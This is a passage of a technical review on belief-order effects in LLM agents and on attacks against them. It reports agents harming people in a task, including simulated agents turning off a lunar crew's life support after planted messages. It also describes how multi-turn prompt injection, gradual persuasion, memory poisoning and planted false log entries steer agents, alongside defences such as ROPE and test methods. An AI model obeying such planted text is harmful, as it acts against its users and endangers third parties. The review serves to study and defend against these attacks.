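An attacker who can write in several places can act at more than one moment. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a single planted message with an attack that spread the harmful goal over up to five turns. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Single message | Spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
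| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Spreading out the attack made it more successful against four models, made little difference to Gemini and never worked against Claude. But timing was not the only difference, because the spread-out attack also adapted to what the agent did and had several chances to succeed. Five independent attempts that each succeed 2.1% of the time would succeed at least once in about 10% of runs, so extra chances alone could explain part of the rise for GPT-5.1. Jiang and colleagues also did not present the same messages in different orders, so their result shows the danger of repeated contact with an attacker rather than an order effect.

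In another of their attacks, the planted material never stated the harmful task but gradually promoted a different priority, for example by including praise for brands when a shopping agent's user wanted low prices. This is a deliberate version of the goal drift in the previous section. The attack succeeded in only 15.8% of cases with Gemini and 5.3% with Claude. With GPT-5.1 it succeeded in 73.7%, compared with 21.5% for spread-out instructions, so an agent that usually resists planted commands can still be vulnerable to slow persuasion.

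Two simple defences worked against different attacks. Repeating the user's request at every round lowered GPT-5.1's rate for gradual persuasion from 73.7% to 31.0%, but hardly changed its rate for spread-out instructions (21.5% to 20.8%). A detector that scans tool results for suspicious instructions lowered the rate for spread-out instructions from 79.9% to 12.7% in GPT-4o and from 93.1% to 6.9% in Qwen-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences against single messages do not reliably stop longer attacks. The full set of results supports this, although the detector worked well against spread-out instructions in several models.

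Attackers can also wait before they begin. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked to kill?* (Habdank, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent ran a lunar habitat's life-support equipment in four-hour shifts. For the first six shifts, the agent received only true readings. From the seventh, the readings came with messages urging it to abandon its duty.

After six shifts of correct work, some agents still turned off the crew's life support when an attack message arrived. Grok 4.7 did so in all six runs when its instructions described the message channel as the source of its assignments, and in none of six when they described it as a channel for messages from a peer. The attack text and its time of arrival were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the instructions described the channel. When the channel was described as the source of assignments,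 GPT-5.6 agents turned off life support in 16 of 17 runs, and the newer GPT-6 agents did so in 1 of 33.

In 45 of the 90 runs in which an agent turned off life support, it turned the equipment back on at least once, and in 26 of those 45 it later turned it off again. A test that ended at the first harmful action would miss these reversals. Habdank never started sending the messages in the first shift, so the experiment does not show whether waiting made the attack stronger or weaker.

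### Planted memories

Long-term memory allows a much longer gap between an agent's reading a text and acting on it. For the attack to work, the agent must read the text in one session, the software must save part of it as a fact about the user, a search in a later session must retrieve that record, and the agent must then comply with it.

Jiang and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded in 34.6% to 67.3% of cases across six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never followed the planted instructions in the previous test, acted on planted memories in 38.8% of cases, possibly because the stored record no longer shows where it came from. An instruction that may look suspicious in a stranger's email looks like something the user wants when it appears in a list of the user's preferences.

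In a single session, text that the agent met recently usually also appears late in its context. Memory also allows text the agent met long ago to appear late, because the software adds the retrieved record to the context just before the decision. Retrieval with time decay might weaken the attack over time, unless the agent kept using the planted record. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the time between planting and retrieval, so they did not measure how long a planted memory stays dangerous.

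Repeating the user's request lowered Claude's rate from 38.8% to 8.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 63.3% to 56.8%. The detector that worked well against spread-out instructions was less effective against false preferences, which need not look like instructions. It lowered Gemini's rate only from 67.3% to 55.1%.

### False information without a command

An attacker can also change what an agent does by planting a false fact and letting the agent draw its own conclusion. As in the earlier example of early stopping, suppose the server agent starts with a 50% belief that the release is to blame and stops at 90% or 10%. It will encounter four genuine clues, the first with a Bayes factor of 3 and the other three with factors of 1/3 each. An attacker adds a false log entry that also appears to have a factor of 3. The table shows what happens when the agent reads that entry first or last.

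| When the agent would meet the false entry | Belief after each item it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the genuine clues | 75%, 90% | Stops and blames the release |
| After the genuine clues | 75%, 50%, 25%, 10% | Stops and clears the release |

In the second case, the agent never reads the false entry. If it had to read all five items, it would end at 25% in either order. The false entry would still do some harm, since the genuine clues alone lead to 10%, but its timing would make no difference. Early false information is more dangerous here because it makes the agent stop searching before finding the evidence against it.

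Real models add errors of their own. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment and in MedEVM, agents made such errors when given misleading text that contained no instructions. Habdank also cites research in which false tool results gave agents a wrong picture of their surroundings and poisoned search results moved them towards false beliefs.

In all the experiments above on early and late steps, the planted text was a request for some action, so the results may not carry over to false facts. A request can succeed as soon as the agent reads it, while a false fact may need time to change which evidence the agent collects. A fair test would vary the step at which a false entry appears, keep the entry and the genuine evidence the same, and record the agent's stated belief as well as its actions. It would also need a condition in which the agent has to read everything, to separate the effect of stopping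 early from that of weighing the evidence unevenly.

### Checking where a value came from

One way to defend an agent without predicting when an attack will come is to check the origin of the values it uses. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, built a system that does this for tool calls that can cause harm, such as sending an email or making a payment. It works in three steps:

1. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted information, but none of the material an attacker could have written. It sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as an email address or an account number. The rule lists the sources that may supply the value, which can be the request itself, a sender the user named, or the user's own protected records.
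2. As the agent works, ordinary software labels everything it reads by origin. It uses evidence such as a verified sender's address and ignores what the text claims about itself.
3. Before each sensitive call, the software checks whether the value appears in full in an accepted source. If it doesn't, the call fails. No language model takes part in this check.

If the user asks the server agent to email its findings to Alice, and a planted log entry supplies another address, the software blocks any email to that address because it appears only in text that an outsider could write. The software does this whether the agent read the entry at step 3 or step 60, and whether the entry was the first line or the last. The order of trusted information can still matter, because the software accepts Alice's real address from the user's protected contacts only after the agent has read them.

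Ma and colleagues proved that, for values with such a rule, nothing that appears only in attacker-written text can pass. The proof assumes that the labels of origin are truthful, that the protected records stay clean, and that the list of sensitive tools and values is complete. The team tested the system on AgentDyn, a set of tasks in which agents often have to change their plans. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

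| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| ROPE | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| ROPE with the same rules for every task | 0% | 25.0% |
| DRIFT | 3.2% | 18.3% |

DRIFT is an earlier defence that predicts a plan from the user's request and checks the agent's actions against it. ROPE stopped nearly all attacks but reduced task completion by 10 percentage points. Much of its advantage came from fitting the rules to each request, a step that used Claude Opus 4.8. With each of three cheaper models instead, task completion without an attack fell to 20.0–23.3%, and 1.6–5.8% of attacks succeeded.

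ROPE also stopped every one of Jiang and colleagues' spread-out instruction attacks on all three models tested. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% against Qwen3-235B and 28.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues explain that spreading out an attack can change what the agent reads and when, but not where the attacker's value came from. They did not test planted memories or gradual persuasion. A memory system that stored an attacker's text as the user's own record would break the assumption that protected records are clean.

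The same rule sometimes blocks legitimate tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE could not distinguish the real number from one that an attacker had put there, so it blocked the payment. When there was no attack, 96 tasks failed after ROPE had blocked a call, and 83 of them failed for this kind of reason.

Across all the tests with standard attacks, 51 attacks succeeded despite the check. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient or through a channel that the rules allowed. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on material that an attacker could write.

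In the same way, ROPE can allow an action based on a false belief. Suppose the user names a release and asks the agent to roll it back if it caused the errors. If a false log entry at step 3 convinces the agent that the release was responsible, ROPE allows the rollback because the user supplied the release name.

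## Designs that reduce order effects

ROPE can block a harmful action, but it leaves the belief behind that action unchanged. Other designs try to stop the order of the evidence from affecting the belief by changing how many times the model reads the evidence, how its attention works, how the software lays out the facts, or when the agent may settle on a conclusion. Calibration training and written reasoning also change order effects, but neither reliably removed them in the EDB-Bio tests.

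### Averaging over several orders

In the simplest design, the software makes several copies of the conversation, shuffles the evidence differently in each, asks the same question in each to get a probability, and averages the answers. If the server agent gives 70% when it reads about the release first and 50% when it reads about the old servers first, the average is 60%.

Eight items have 40,320 orders, so in practice the software has to use a sample. By the formula given earlier, a random sample of 100 orders leaves an error of at most 5 percentage points. The error is that large only if a model answers 0% in half the orders and 100% in the other half, and real models usually vary much less. Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with eight worked examples in 16 random orders. The probability of the right answer had an average standard deviation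 of 1.6 points across orders, so a sample of 16 orders leaves an error of about 0.4 points.

Another option is to rotate the list so that every item takes each position once. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) includes this method, which needs one run per item, or eight runs for eight items. Rotation balances the items' positions but not which item comes before which. If the release timing comes just before the old-server errors in the original list, it also comes before them in seven of the eight rotations. A model that overreacts to the contrast between the two would keep most of its bias. Adding the eight rotations of the reversed list fixes this, because each of the two facts then comes before the other in half of the 16 orders.

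Adding a second order tends to help most. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), it raised accuracy by 3.5 points in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 3.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while the third and fourth orders added less. Voting across the orders discards each answer's confidence, and it left more disagreement than averaging did. Software can reduce the computation needed by running the orders as one batch, as in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025).

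Averaging makes an answer more stable but doesn't add knowledge the model lacks. In Chlon and colleagues' test, accuracy was 69.9% for a single order and 70.1% for the average, a difference that could be chance. The model was wrong in every sampled order on 319 of the 359 questions the average got wrong. The benefit also depends on the model. When they reordered passages of evidence for 3,059 factual questions, averaging lowered log loss by 0.104 nats per token in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.010 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) also tracks a conservative lower probability across the orders. If that value is far below the average, an agent has a reason to gather more evidence before it acts.

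All these tests give the model a fixed set of items, whereas an agent's actions determine what it reads next. The earlier agent, for example, reads two clues against the release, reaches 90% and stops. Averaging its answers over both orders of those clues still gives 90%, because the average leaves out the two clues it never read. Repeating the whole task does not solve this either, since each run collects different evidence. Shuffling the agent's history would also put some results before the commands that produced them. Chlon and colleagues say that averaging is valid only when order is not part of the task, which excludes chronologies and records of reasoning.

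An agent can still use averaging just before an important decision. The software would extract the facts collected so far and shuffle them in separate copies, keeping their timestamps so that averaging doesn't hide real updates, such as a newer disk reading. This would reduce errors in weighing the facts but not the effect of order on which facts the agent found. Reading 50,000 tokens in 16 orders also takes 800,000 tokens for a single decision.

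### Attention that ignores order

A model can avoid this repetition if its attention treats a set of documents as unordered. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) studied this approach in models that read both images and text. Swapping two items changes their position numbers and, under the causal mask, which one can draw on the other. The researchers fixed each effect separately in LLaVA, using 75 questions about images with the four possible answers in all 24 orders.

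| What stays fixed when the answers move | Same choice in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Positions | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Mask | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Both | 96.0% | 32.4% |

Fixing only one made the model less consistent than before, so a design has to handle both. Cheng and colleagues adapted an earlier method for text, Set Encoding, which does this as follows:

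1. The software divides the prompt into a fixed beginning, a set of units whose order should not matter, and a fixed ending. For the server agent, the beginning might hold the instructions, the units three reports, and the ending the question.
2. Every unit gets the same starting position. If the beginning fills positions 0 to 99 and the reports have 30, 50 and 40 tokens, all three start at position 100. The ending starts at 150, after the longest report.
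3. Each token in a report can draw on the beginning and on earlier tokens in the same report, but not on the other reports.
4. The ending can draw on everything before it, and the model answers from there.

Swapping two reports now doesn't change any token's position or which tokens it can attend to, so in exact arithmetic the answer must stay the same. But computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can round differently. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, LLaVA made the same choice in every order for 93.3% of the questions. It did so for 100% of them with 32-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers and a fixed order of calculation.

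Reducing order effects this way often lowers accuracy. Across three models and eight sets of questions, consistency improved in all 24 combinations, but average accuracy fell in 18. Part of the reason may be that the model processes each unit without information from the others, which matters most when one unit is an image and the other a question about it. Letting these units attend to each other in both directions is still independent of order, and it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on one set of questions from 56.5% to 79.9%.

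The team also retrained part of the attention layers to reproduce the original model's answers in the original order. The share of questions answered correctly in every order was 1.95 to 4.20 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. This share was similar to or higher than with a majority vote, which runs the model once for each order. Training therefore recovers some of the lost ability, and each answer still needs only one run.

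These were small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, answering single questions. An agent could use the method for a batch of search results, but not for its whole history, because each result there has to follow the command that produced it. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models do not have.

Chlon and colleagues found that removing position information reduces order effects but makes predictions worse when order matters. They restarted the position numbers at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the causal mask in place. When order carried no information, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold, and log loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, log loss rose from 0.124 to 0.660. The model could no longer reliably identify the first example. Designers therefore have to decide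 in advance which items are exchangeable, and an agent can miss a real update if they wrongly treat ordered items as exchangeable.

### Evidence ledgers

A ledger changes the prompt instead of the model. It lists the facts by source and by how they relate to each other, so the model does not have to work out the sources and relations from a long history. In the server example, the ledger might list an alert and an email that forwards it as one observation, and list the errors on the old servers separately.

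Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this idea with 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree. They measured the order effect by swapping the positions of two conflicting reports in the text while keeping the times of the events the same. The effect is the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose one of the two answers. They then added different material to the prompt:

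| Added material | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| The relevant facts restated in prose | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| The same facts in a ledger | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Sorting the facts into a ledger reduced the order effect by only 4.5 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 1.1 points in Qwen3.6-27B, and only the first reduction was statistically significant. The ledger seems to remove almost the whole effect when compared with the original prompt, but irrelevant text containing no evidence accounts for 65% of that reduction in Qwen3.5-27B and 61% in Qwen3.6-27B. Restating the facts accounts for most of the rest.

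One possible explanation is that any added text separates the last report from the question, which reduces the advantage of being near the end. The experiment does not test this, and the order effect in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B instead rose by about 18 points with the irrelevant text and 10 points with the ledger. To find out whether a ledger helps, a developer therefore needs to compare it with the same amount of irrelevant text on the model in question. Some models may not need a ledger. In the main benchmark, GPT-6 Sol had an order effect of only 0.2 points without one, and its answers depended almost entirely on when the events happened.

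The ledger did help in another way, by making the two larger models 9.4 and 10.6 points more responsive to whether two reports came from separate observations or from the same one. Adding a written rule for weighing evidence made them 39.2 and 47.2 points more responsive to each source's record of accuracy. In Qwen3.5-27B, however, the rule also reduced the influence of event time by 11.8 points compared with the ledger alone, which made the model less sensitive to real updates. Event time still had more influence than it did with the original prompt.

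The software has to rebuild and resend the ledger as evidence arrives, which uses extra tokens. Accuracy is a larger problem, because Zhang and colleagues wrote correct ledgers themselves, whereas an agent would have to write its own. If the agent recorded "the release caused the errors" as a fact at step 3, the ledger would preserve an early conclusion just as a bad summary does.

### Training a model to track where evidence came from

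Instead of explaining in each prompt which reports are copies, developers can train a model to use this information. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, did this with Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Each training example was a family of short texts about one yes-or-no question. The texts stated which reports contained new measurements and which only repeated earlier ones, so the researchers could calculate the correct Bayesian answer. The training minimised a sum of four errors:

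loss = answer error + 4 × copy error + 2 × update error + order error

The answer error compares the model's probability with the correct one. The copy error penalises any change in belief after a report that adds no evidence. The update error penalises a change of the wrong size after new evidence, including when copies came before it. The order error penalises any difference in the final log-odds when two new observations swap places.

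Copies had a much smaller effect after this training. With ordinary training, eight copies of existing evidence moved Qwen's belief by an average of 4.4 decibans, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. With the full training, they moved it by 0.4 decibans. The model still responded to new observations about as accurately as before, so it had not simply learned to ignore everything.

The order error itself contributed little. When Qwen trained only on the answer and copy errors, swapping two observations changed its belief by an average of 0.51 decibans. Adding the update error, along with the extra texts it requires, reduced this to 0.19. Then adding the order error reduced it only to 0.16, and raised the effect of copies from 0.33 to 0.42 decibans. These comparisons come from a single training run, but they suggest that learning the right size of update improved consistency more than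 penalising order directly.

The method requires retraining, with 13 texts per family instead of 7. It also assumes that the descriptions of where reports came from are correct. If a new measurement is wrongly described as a copy, the model will tend to ignore real evidence. The order test used only two observations at a time, while a long investigation can have hundreds of steps.

### DeepRewind and reversible commitments

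None of these designs stops an agent from settling on an answer too early and then searching in the wrong place. MedEVM's harness prevented this in diagnosis by reviewing the evidence before the agent submitted its answer. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) extends the idea to agents that search the web and write research reports. Its system checks each intermediate conclusion before the agent adopts it and can undo the conclusion later.

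It records the investigation as a graph. Some nodes hold sources and evidence, and others hold the agent's claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plans and draft text. Links show which items support, contradict or depend on each other. A language model predicts how a new commitment would change the graph, but it may not create or rewrite evidence. The system calculates its belief in each claim from a sum:

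belief = σ(starting value + supporting evidence − contradicting evidence)

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability, and each piece of evidence counts in proportion to its strength and its source's reliability. As in the Bayesian sum, the order of the evidence does not affect belief in a claim as long as the weights stay the same. Order can still affect the scores of hypotheses, because they include an extra term for the agent's existing commitments.

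Before each commitment, DeepRewind estimates four quantities between 0 and 1:

- **κ, narrowing:** how far the commitment would reduce uncertainty between the competing hypotheses.
- **λ, information loss:** the share of the evidence on the claim that contradicts it.
- **γ, recovery cost:** how much later work would need repair if the commitment proved wrong.
- **TC, trigger coverage:** how likely the remaining research is to expose such a mistake.

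It then calculates

risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC)

and allows the commitment only if the risk is at most 0.35. It also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief between 40% and 60%.

Suppose the server agent is about to commit to blaming the release. This would raise its belief in that hypothesis from 50% to 92%, so κ is 0.6. A quarter of the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, so λ is 0.25. Five later items would depend on it, so γ is 0.75 at the system's settings. The average of the three is 0.53. If the agent still plans to check the old servers and TC is 0.5, the risk is 0.27, and DeepRewind allows the commitment. If it plans few further checks and TC is 0.2, the risk is 0.43, and the agent must keep investigating or restate the claim.

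After committing to a claim, the system watches for strong contradicting evidence from a reliable source. If such evidence arrives and belief in the claim falls below 50%, the system withdraws the commitment and any justifications used only for it. It marks dependent plans and draft text as out of date but keeps findings that have independent support. For example, if the old servers turned out to be failing too, the agent would drop its conclusion about the release but keep what it had learned about the database.

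The researchers tested the system by inserting invented evidence before an agent running on GPT-4o began its research. Resistance is the share of runs in which the agent did not adopt the inserted position before finding independent support on the web.

| Early evidence | Resistance without DeepRewind | Resistance with DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim under study | 43.8% | 72.4% |
| Contradicts the claim | 38.2% | 76.0% |
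| Distracts from the question | 61.2% | 83.4% |

The reports also improved, which matters because an agent that never committed to anything would score well on resistance too. When contradicting evidence came early, the agent found 18.2% of the expected insights on one benchmark with DeepRewind and 13.5% without it. This is good evidence that DeepRewind protects against misleading early text, but the results do not measure how much of the harm came from the text arriving early, because they do not include the same text arriving late.

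DeepRewind also lowered the rate of premature commitments from 31.7% to 13.1%. Most of the reduction came from blocking, which brought the rate to 14.5% on its own, while rollback alone left it at 31.2%. But a commitment counts as premature only if later evidence in the same run overturns it. Delaying commitments leaves less time for that to happen, which lowers the rate even if the conclusions are no better. The gain in insights is more convincing. On the same benchmark, without any inserted evidence, the agent found 16.2% of the insights with neither blocking nor rollback, 17.8% with rollback alone, 19.0% with blocking alone and 19.6% with both.

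DeepRewind's overhead is modest, at 6.5% more input tokens, 4.2% more output tokens and 14% more time, but it may delay a correct conclusion. The rule also has a weakness early in a search, when it matters most. The agent may have found no contradicting evidence simply because it has not looked, so λ is 0 and the commitment appears safer. Abaskohi and colleagues found such cases among their failed runs.

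The thresholds were also set by hand, and only a few settings were tried. The tests with misleading evidence used GPT-4o, an old model, both as the agent and to predict the effects of commitments. The main tests, which had no misleading evidence, included three newer agents and found similar gains in the number of insights. Nobody has checked whether the predictions about the graph are accurate.

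### Two systems that maintain explicit beliefs

Two systems from October 2026 are built around an explicit record of the agent's beliefs. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) introduces PoS, which replaces the growing history with a description of the current situation. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) introduces BeliefWeaver, which stores what the agent has learned from failed attempts.

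PoS records the relevant objects, their states and the relations between them, along with the goal and what the agent still has to learn and do. Showing the goal at every step also reminds the agent of it. After each action, the agent drafts an update, and a separate call to the model checks it for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. The agent then corrects the draft.

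PoS also detects when the agent is stuck. Over a window of recent steps, it measures the share P of open questions or unfinished tasks that remain unresolved, the share S of steps without progress, and how often the situation repeats, R. It calculates

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

separately for questions and tasks, and uses the lower value. If 80% of the questions remain open, 75% of the steps made no progress and the situation repeated less often than that, health is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. When health falls too low, PoS tells the agent to stop repeating an action, or to look for evidence that would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

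BeliefWeaver keeps a list of possible repairs for a failed task. Before trying one, it runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the system, and it tries the repair only if the result fits the explanation behind it. If the repair does not improve the task's score, BeliefWeaver restores an earlier checkpoint but keeps the evidence from the attempt, so a failed repair can lower the priority of related, untried repairs.

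| | PoS | BeliefWeaver |
|---|---|---|
| Main record | The current situation and what remains unresolved | Possible repairs and the results of past attempts |
| Main intervention | Corrects inconsistent updates and redirects a stuck agent | Checks a repair before trying it and undoes failures |
| Example of improvement | 24.3% to 38.8% of software failures diagnosed | 48.6% to 53.7% average score on 113 command-line tasks |
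| Price | 5.06 times as many tokens | 33.4 controller calls per task |

The PoS result comes from 103 cases much like the server example, with Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent. Accuracy fell to 31.1% without the consistency check and to 34.0% without the detection of stuck agents, so both parts seem to help. But the agent with the full history used a fifth as many tokens, and the researchers did not test whether running it five times and combining its answers would work as well.

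BeliefWeaver's gain is smaller, and part of it comes from two simpler features, checkpoints and rollback, which alone raised the score from 48.6% to 51.5%. Adding diagnostics lowered it to 49.8%, and adding persistent beliefs and checks before each attempt raised it to 53.7%. The controller's calls cost an estimated $0.55 per task, but the agent needed fewer steps, and its own cost fell from $4.06 to $3.39. The full system may therefore cost about as much as the original agent.

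Neither team presented the same evidence in different orders, so these gains do not show that order effects became smaller. The designs suggest different risks. PoS builds each belief from the previous one, so it can carry an early mistake forward, or give a new result too much weight, as long as the update looks consistent. BeliefWeaver calculates each belief by multiplying factors for all the evidence it has kept, so the order of that evidence does not affect the product. But it then subtracts a penalty if the latest repair attempt failed, which is a deliberate recency effect.

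BeliefWeaver also needs a reliable way to score each attempt and to undo it. Software can restore a test server from a checkpoint, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent to customers about the outage.

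## How to measure order effects in agents

Nobody has yet shown whether PoS or BeliefWeaver reduces order effects. The basic test is to give an agent the same evidence in different orders and compare the results. This requires care because agents vary from run to run, can skip evidence, and choose much of what they read.

### A paired-order test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether order affects the server agent's diagnosis. The test has six steps:

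1. Choose facts whose order carries no information, such as the release timing, the errors on the old servers and a slow database query. Give each fact its timestamp.
2. Fix the wording of every fact, the instructions, the tools and any irrelevant material.
3. Choose the orders before the first run and save them. A random order and its reverse are enough to start with.
4. Run the agent at least twice in each order, with the same server, files and memory at the start of every run.
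5. Record which facts the agent read, its stated belief after the last one, its next action and its final answer.
6. Compare runs that had different orders, then compare runs that had the same order.

In the simplest version, the software delivers the facts one at a time as incoming reports, so the agent can't change their order.

Step 1 can rule out a lot of ready-made material. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models that read text and images. They had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one set because the question or its answers referred to an image by its position, such as "the second picture".

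Step 2 is difficult because other things in the prompt also have an order. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found an example in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents follow planted instructions. The benchmark's code lists the agent's tools in an order that depends on a random number drawn when Python starts. Changing only that number changed up to 17% of one agent's results. Sorting the tools by name made the order stable, but it put the attackers' tools first because their names were capitalised. For Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded with this order and 118 with its reverse. A tester should therefore use the same tool order in both halves of a comparison, and ideally repeat the comparison with several tool orders.

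Failed runs need their own category. When the model server rejected every request, Agent Security Bench reported an attack success rate of 0%, as if the agent had resisted every attack. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), two models gave no valid answer in roughly 90% or more of cases, often because they reached their output limit. If one order makes an agent run out of tokens more often, that is also a finding, but it is different from a changed diagnosis.

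### Asking for a belief in a copy

Asking an agent about its belief can alter the run if the question and answer stay in the context. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an earlier answer, and changed it less often, when they could see it. The tester should therefore ask the question in a copy of the conversation, record the answer and delete the copy. The copy should have no working tools and no access to the agent's memory, or the question could still affect the original run.

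*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used such temporary questions to track models' beliefs as evidence arrived. Each question had lettered answers, and the study recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. Because models can favour a particular letter, the study asked each question several times, rotating the answers through the letters, and averaged the results.

Questioning a copy of the agent keeps the question from affecting the original run, but the wording can still influence the answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a model's reasoning at 240 points and made it choose an action. Adding a neutral sentence that named no action changed the preferred choice in 9.6% of cases. Testers therefore need to ask the same question at the same point in every order, then check the result with a second wording.

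The same method can measure the beliefs that agents show through their actions, using a choice of tool calls like the one Geng and colleagues used. The tester could ask one copy of the server agent for the probability that the release is to blame, and have another copy choose between rolling back the release and investigating further. Using separate copies prevents the stated probability from influencing the choice.

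### Subtracting ordinary variation

An agent can give two different answers to exactly the same input. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always pick its most probable next word, commercial services are not fully consistent. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests, identical reruns changed 13.8% of the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. The basic measure therefore subtracts this variation:

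excess disagreement = disagreement between orders − disagreement between identical repeats

Subtracting the rate at which answers change across identical repeats can remove much of an apparent order effect. Paruchuri and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro medical questions with supporting passages. Its answer changed at least once across six orders of the passages for 20% of the questions, and across six identical repeats for 11%, leaving an excess of 9 points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 21% and 15%, leaving 6 points. Bounite and Iklassov found that the excess can be much larger in models that decide whether to allow an agent's tool call. Six such models decided differently on two random orders of the same evidence in 7–47% of comparisons, and on identical copies in at most 2.8%.

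The number of repeats has to match the number of orders. If an agent blames the release 90% of the time whatever the order, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. Comparing six orders with two repeats of one order would then show 29 points more disagreement across orders, even though order has no effect.

### How many runs a test needs

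Take a hypothetical test with 100 tasks. The final answer differs between the two orders in 20 tasks and between two identical repeats in 8, so the excess is 12 points. If the two rates are treated as independent, the standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.048

The 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or about 2.5 to 21.5 points. Order probably matters, but the effect could be small or very large. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 360 tasks, and narrowing it to 3 points would take about 1,000. Each task needs at least three runs, two in one order and one in the other, so the 5-point margin requires about 1,080 runs.

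The two rates aren't independent, because they come from the same tasks. Suppose that 15 tasks disagree only between orders, 3 only between repeats, and 5 in both comparisons. Calculating the difference for each task narrows the interval to about 4 to 20 points. A McNemar test compares the 15 with the 3. If order had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 0.8% of the time.

Such calculations still assume that the tasks are independent, and twenty tasks built from one template may not be. Bounite and Iklassov's 400 cases came from ten scenarios, so they also ran a test that treated each scenario as one unit. The effect of changing the tool order was significant for three agents in the test by case, but for only two in the test by scenario.

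Disagreement is also a poor detector of small effects. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of an outcome with a probability of 50% in one condition and 60% in another. Two runs in the first condition disagree 50% of the time, and so do one run from each. If the tester repeats both orders and averages their repeat rates, the expected excess for a yes-or-no answer is

(p − q)²

where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" in the two orders. A shift from 50% to 60% therefore adds only one point. An excess of 12 points could mean that order completely determines the answer in 12% of tasks, or that it shifts the probability by about 35 points in every task. To distinguish these cases, the tester needs enough repeats to estimate p and q for each task.

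### Measuring direction and size

The rate at which reordering changes an agent's answers doesn't show which order favours which answer, and an average can hide those changes, so a report on order effects needs both measures. When the tool order changed in Agent Security Bench, 7.0% of Gemma-3-27B's results changed, but its overall attack success rate stayed at 8.2% because the changes cancelled out. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found the same with multiple-choice questions. Letting a Llama model reason first hardly changed how often reordering altered its answer (from 54.7% to 53.3%), but a measure of its bias towards particular answer positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81.

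For stated beliefs, the first-position advantage gives a direction. It is the measure in EDB-Bio's order test, and it starts by converting each probability p to decibans:

L = 10 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

first-position advantage = L with the item first − average L with the item later

If the server agent's belief is 60% when the release timing comes first and 55% when it comes later, the advantage is 1.76 − 0.87, or about 0.9 decibans. For an item that counts against the hypothesis, the sign must be reversed so that a positive number still means primacy.

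If there are more than two possible causes, the tester can compare the whole set of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

This measure has no direction, and random variation always pushes it above zero, so it also needs a baseline from identical repeats.

The two measures can rank the same changes differently:

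| Belief in one order | Belief in the other | Difference in decibans | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 3.7 | 0.021 |
| 98% | 99.8% | 10.1 | 0.004 |

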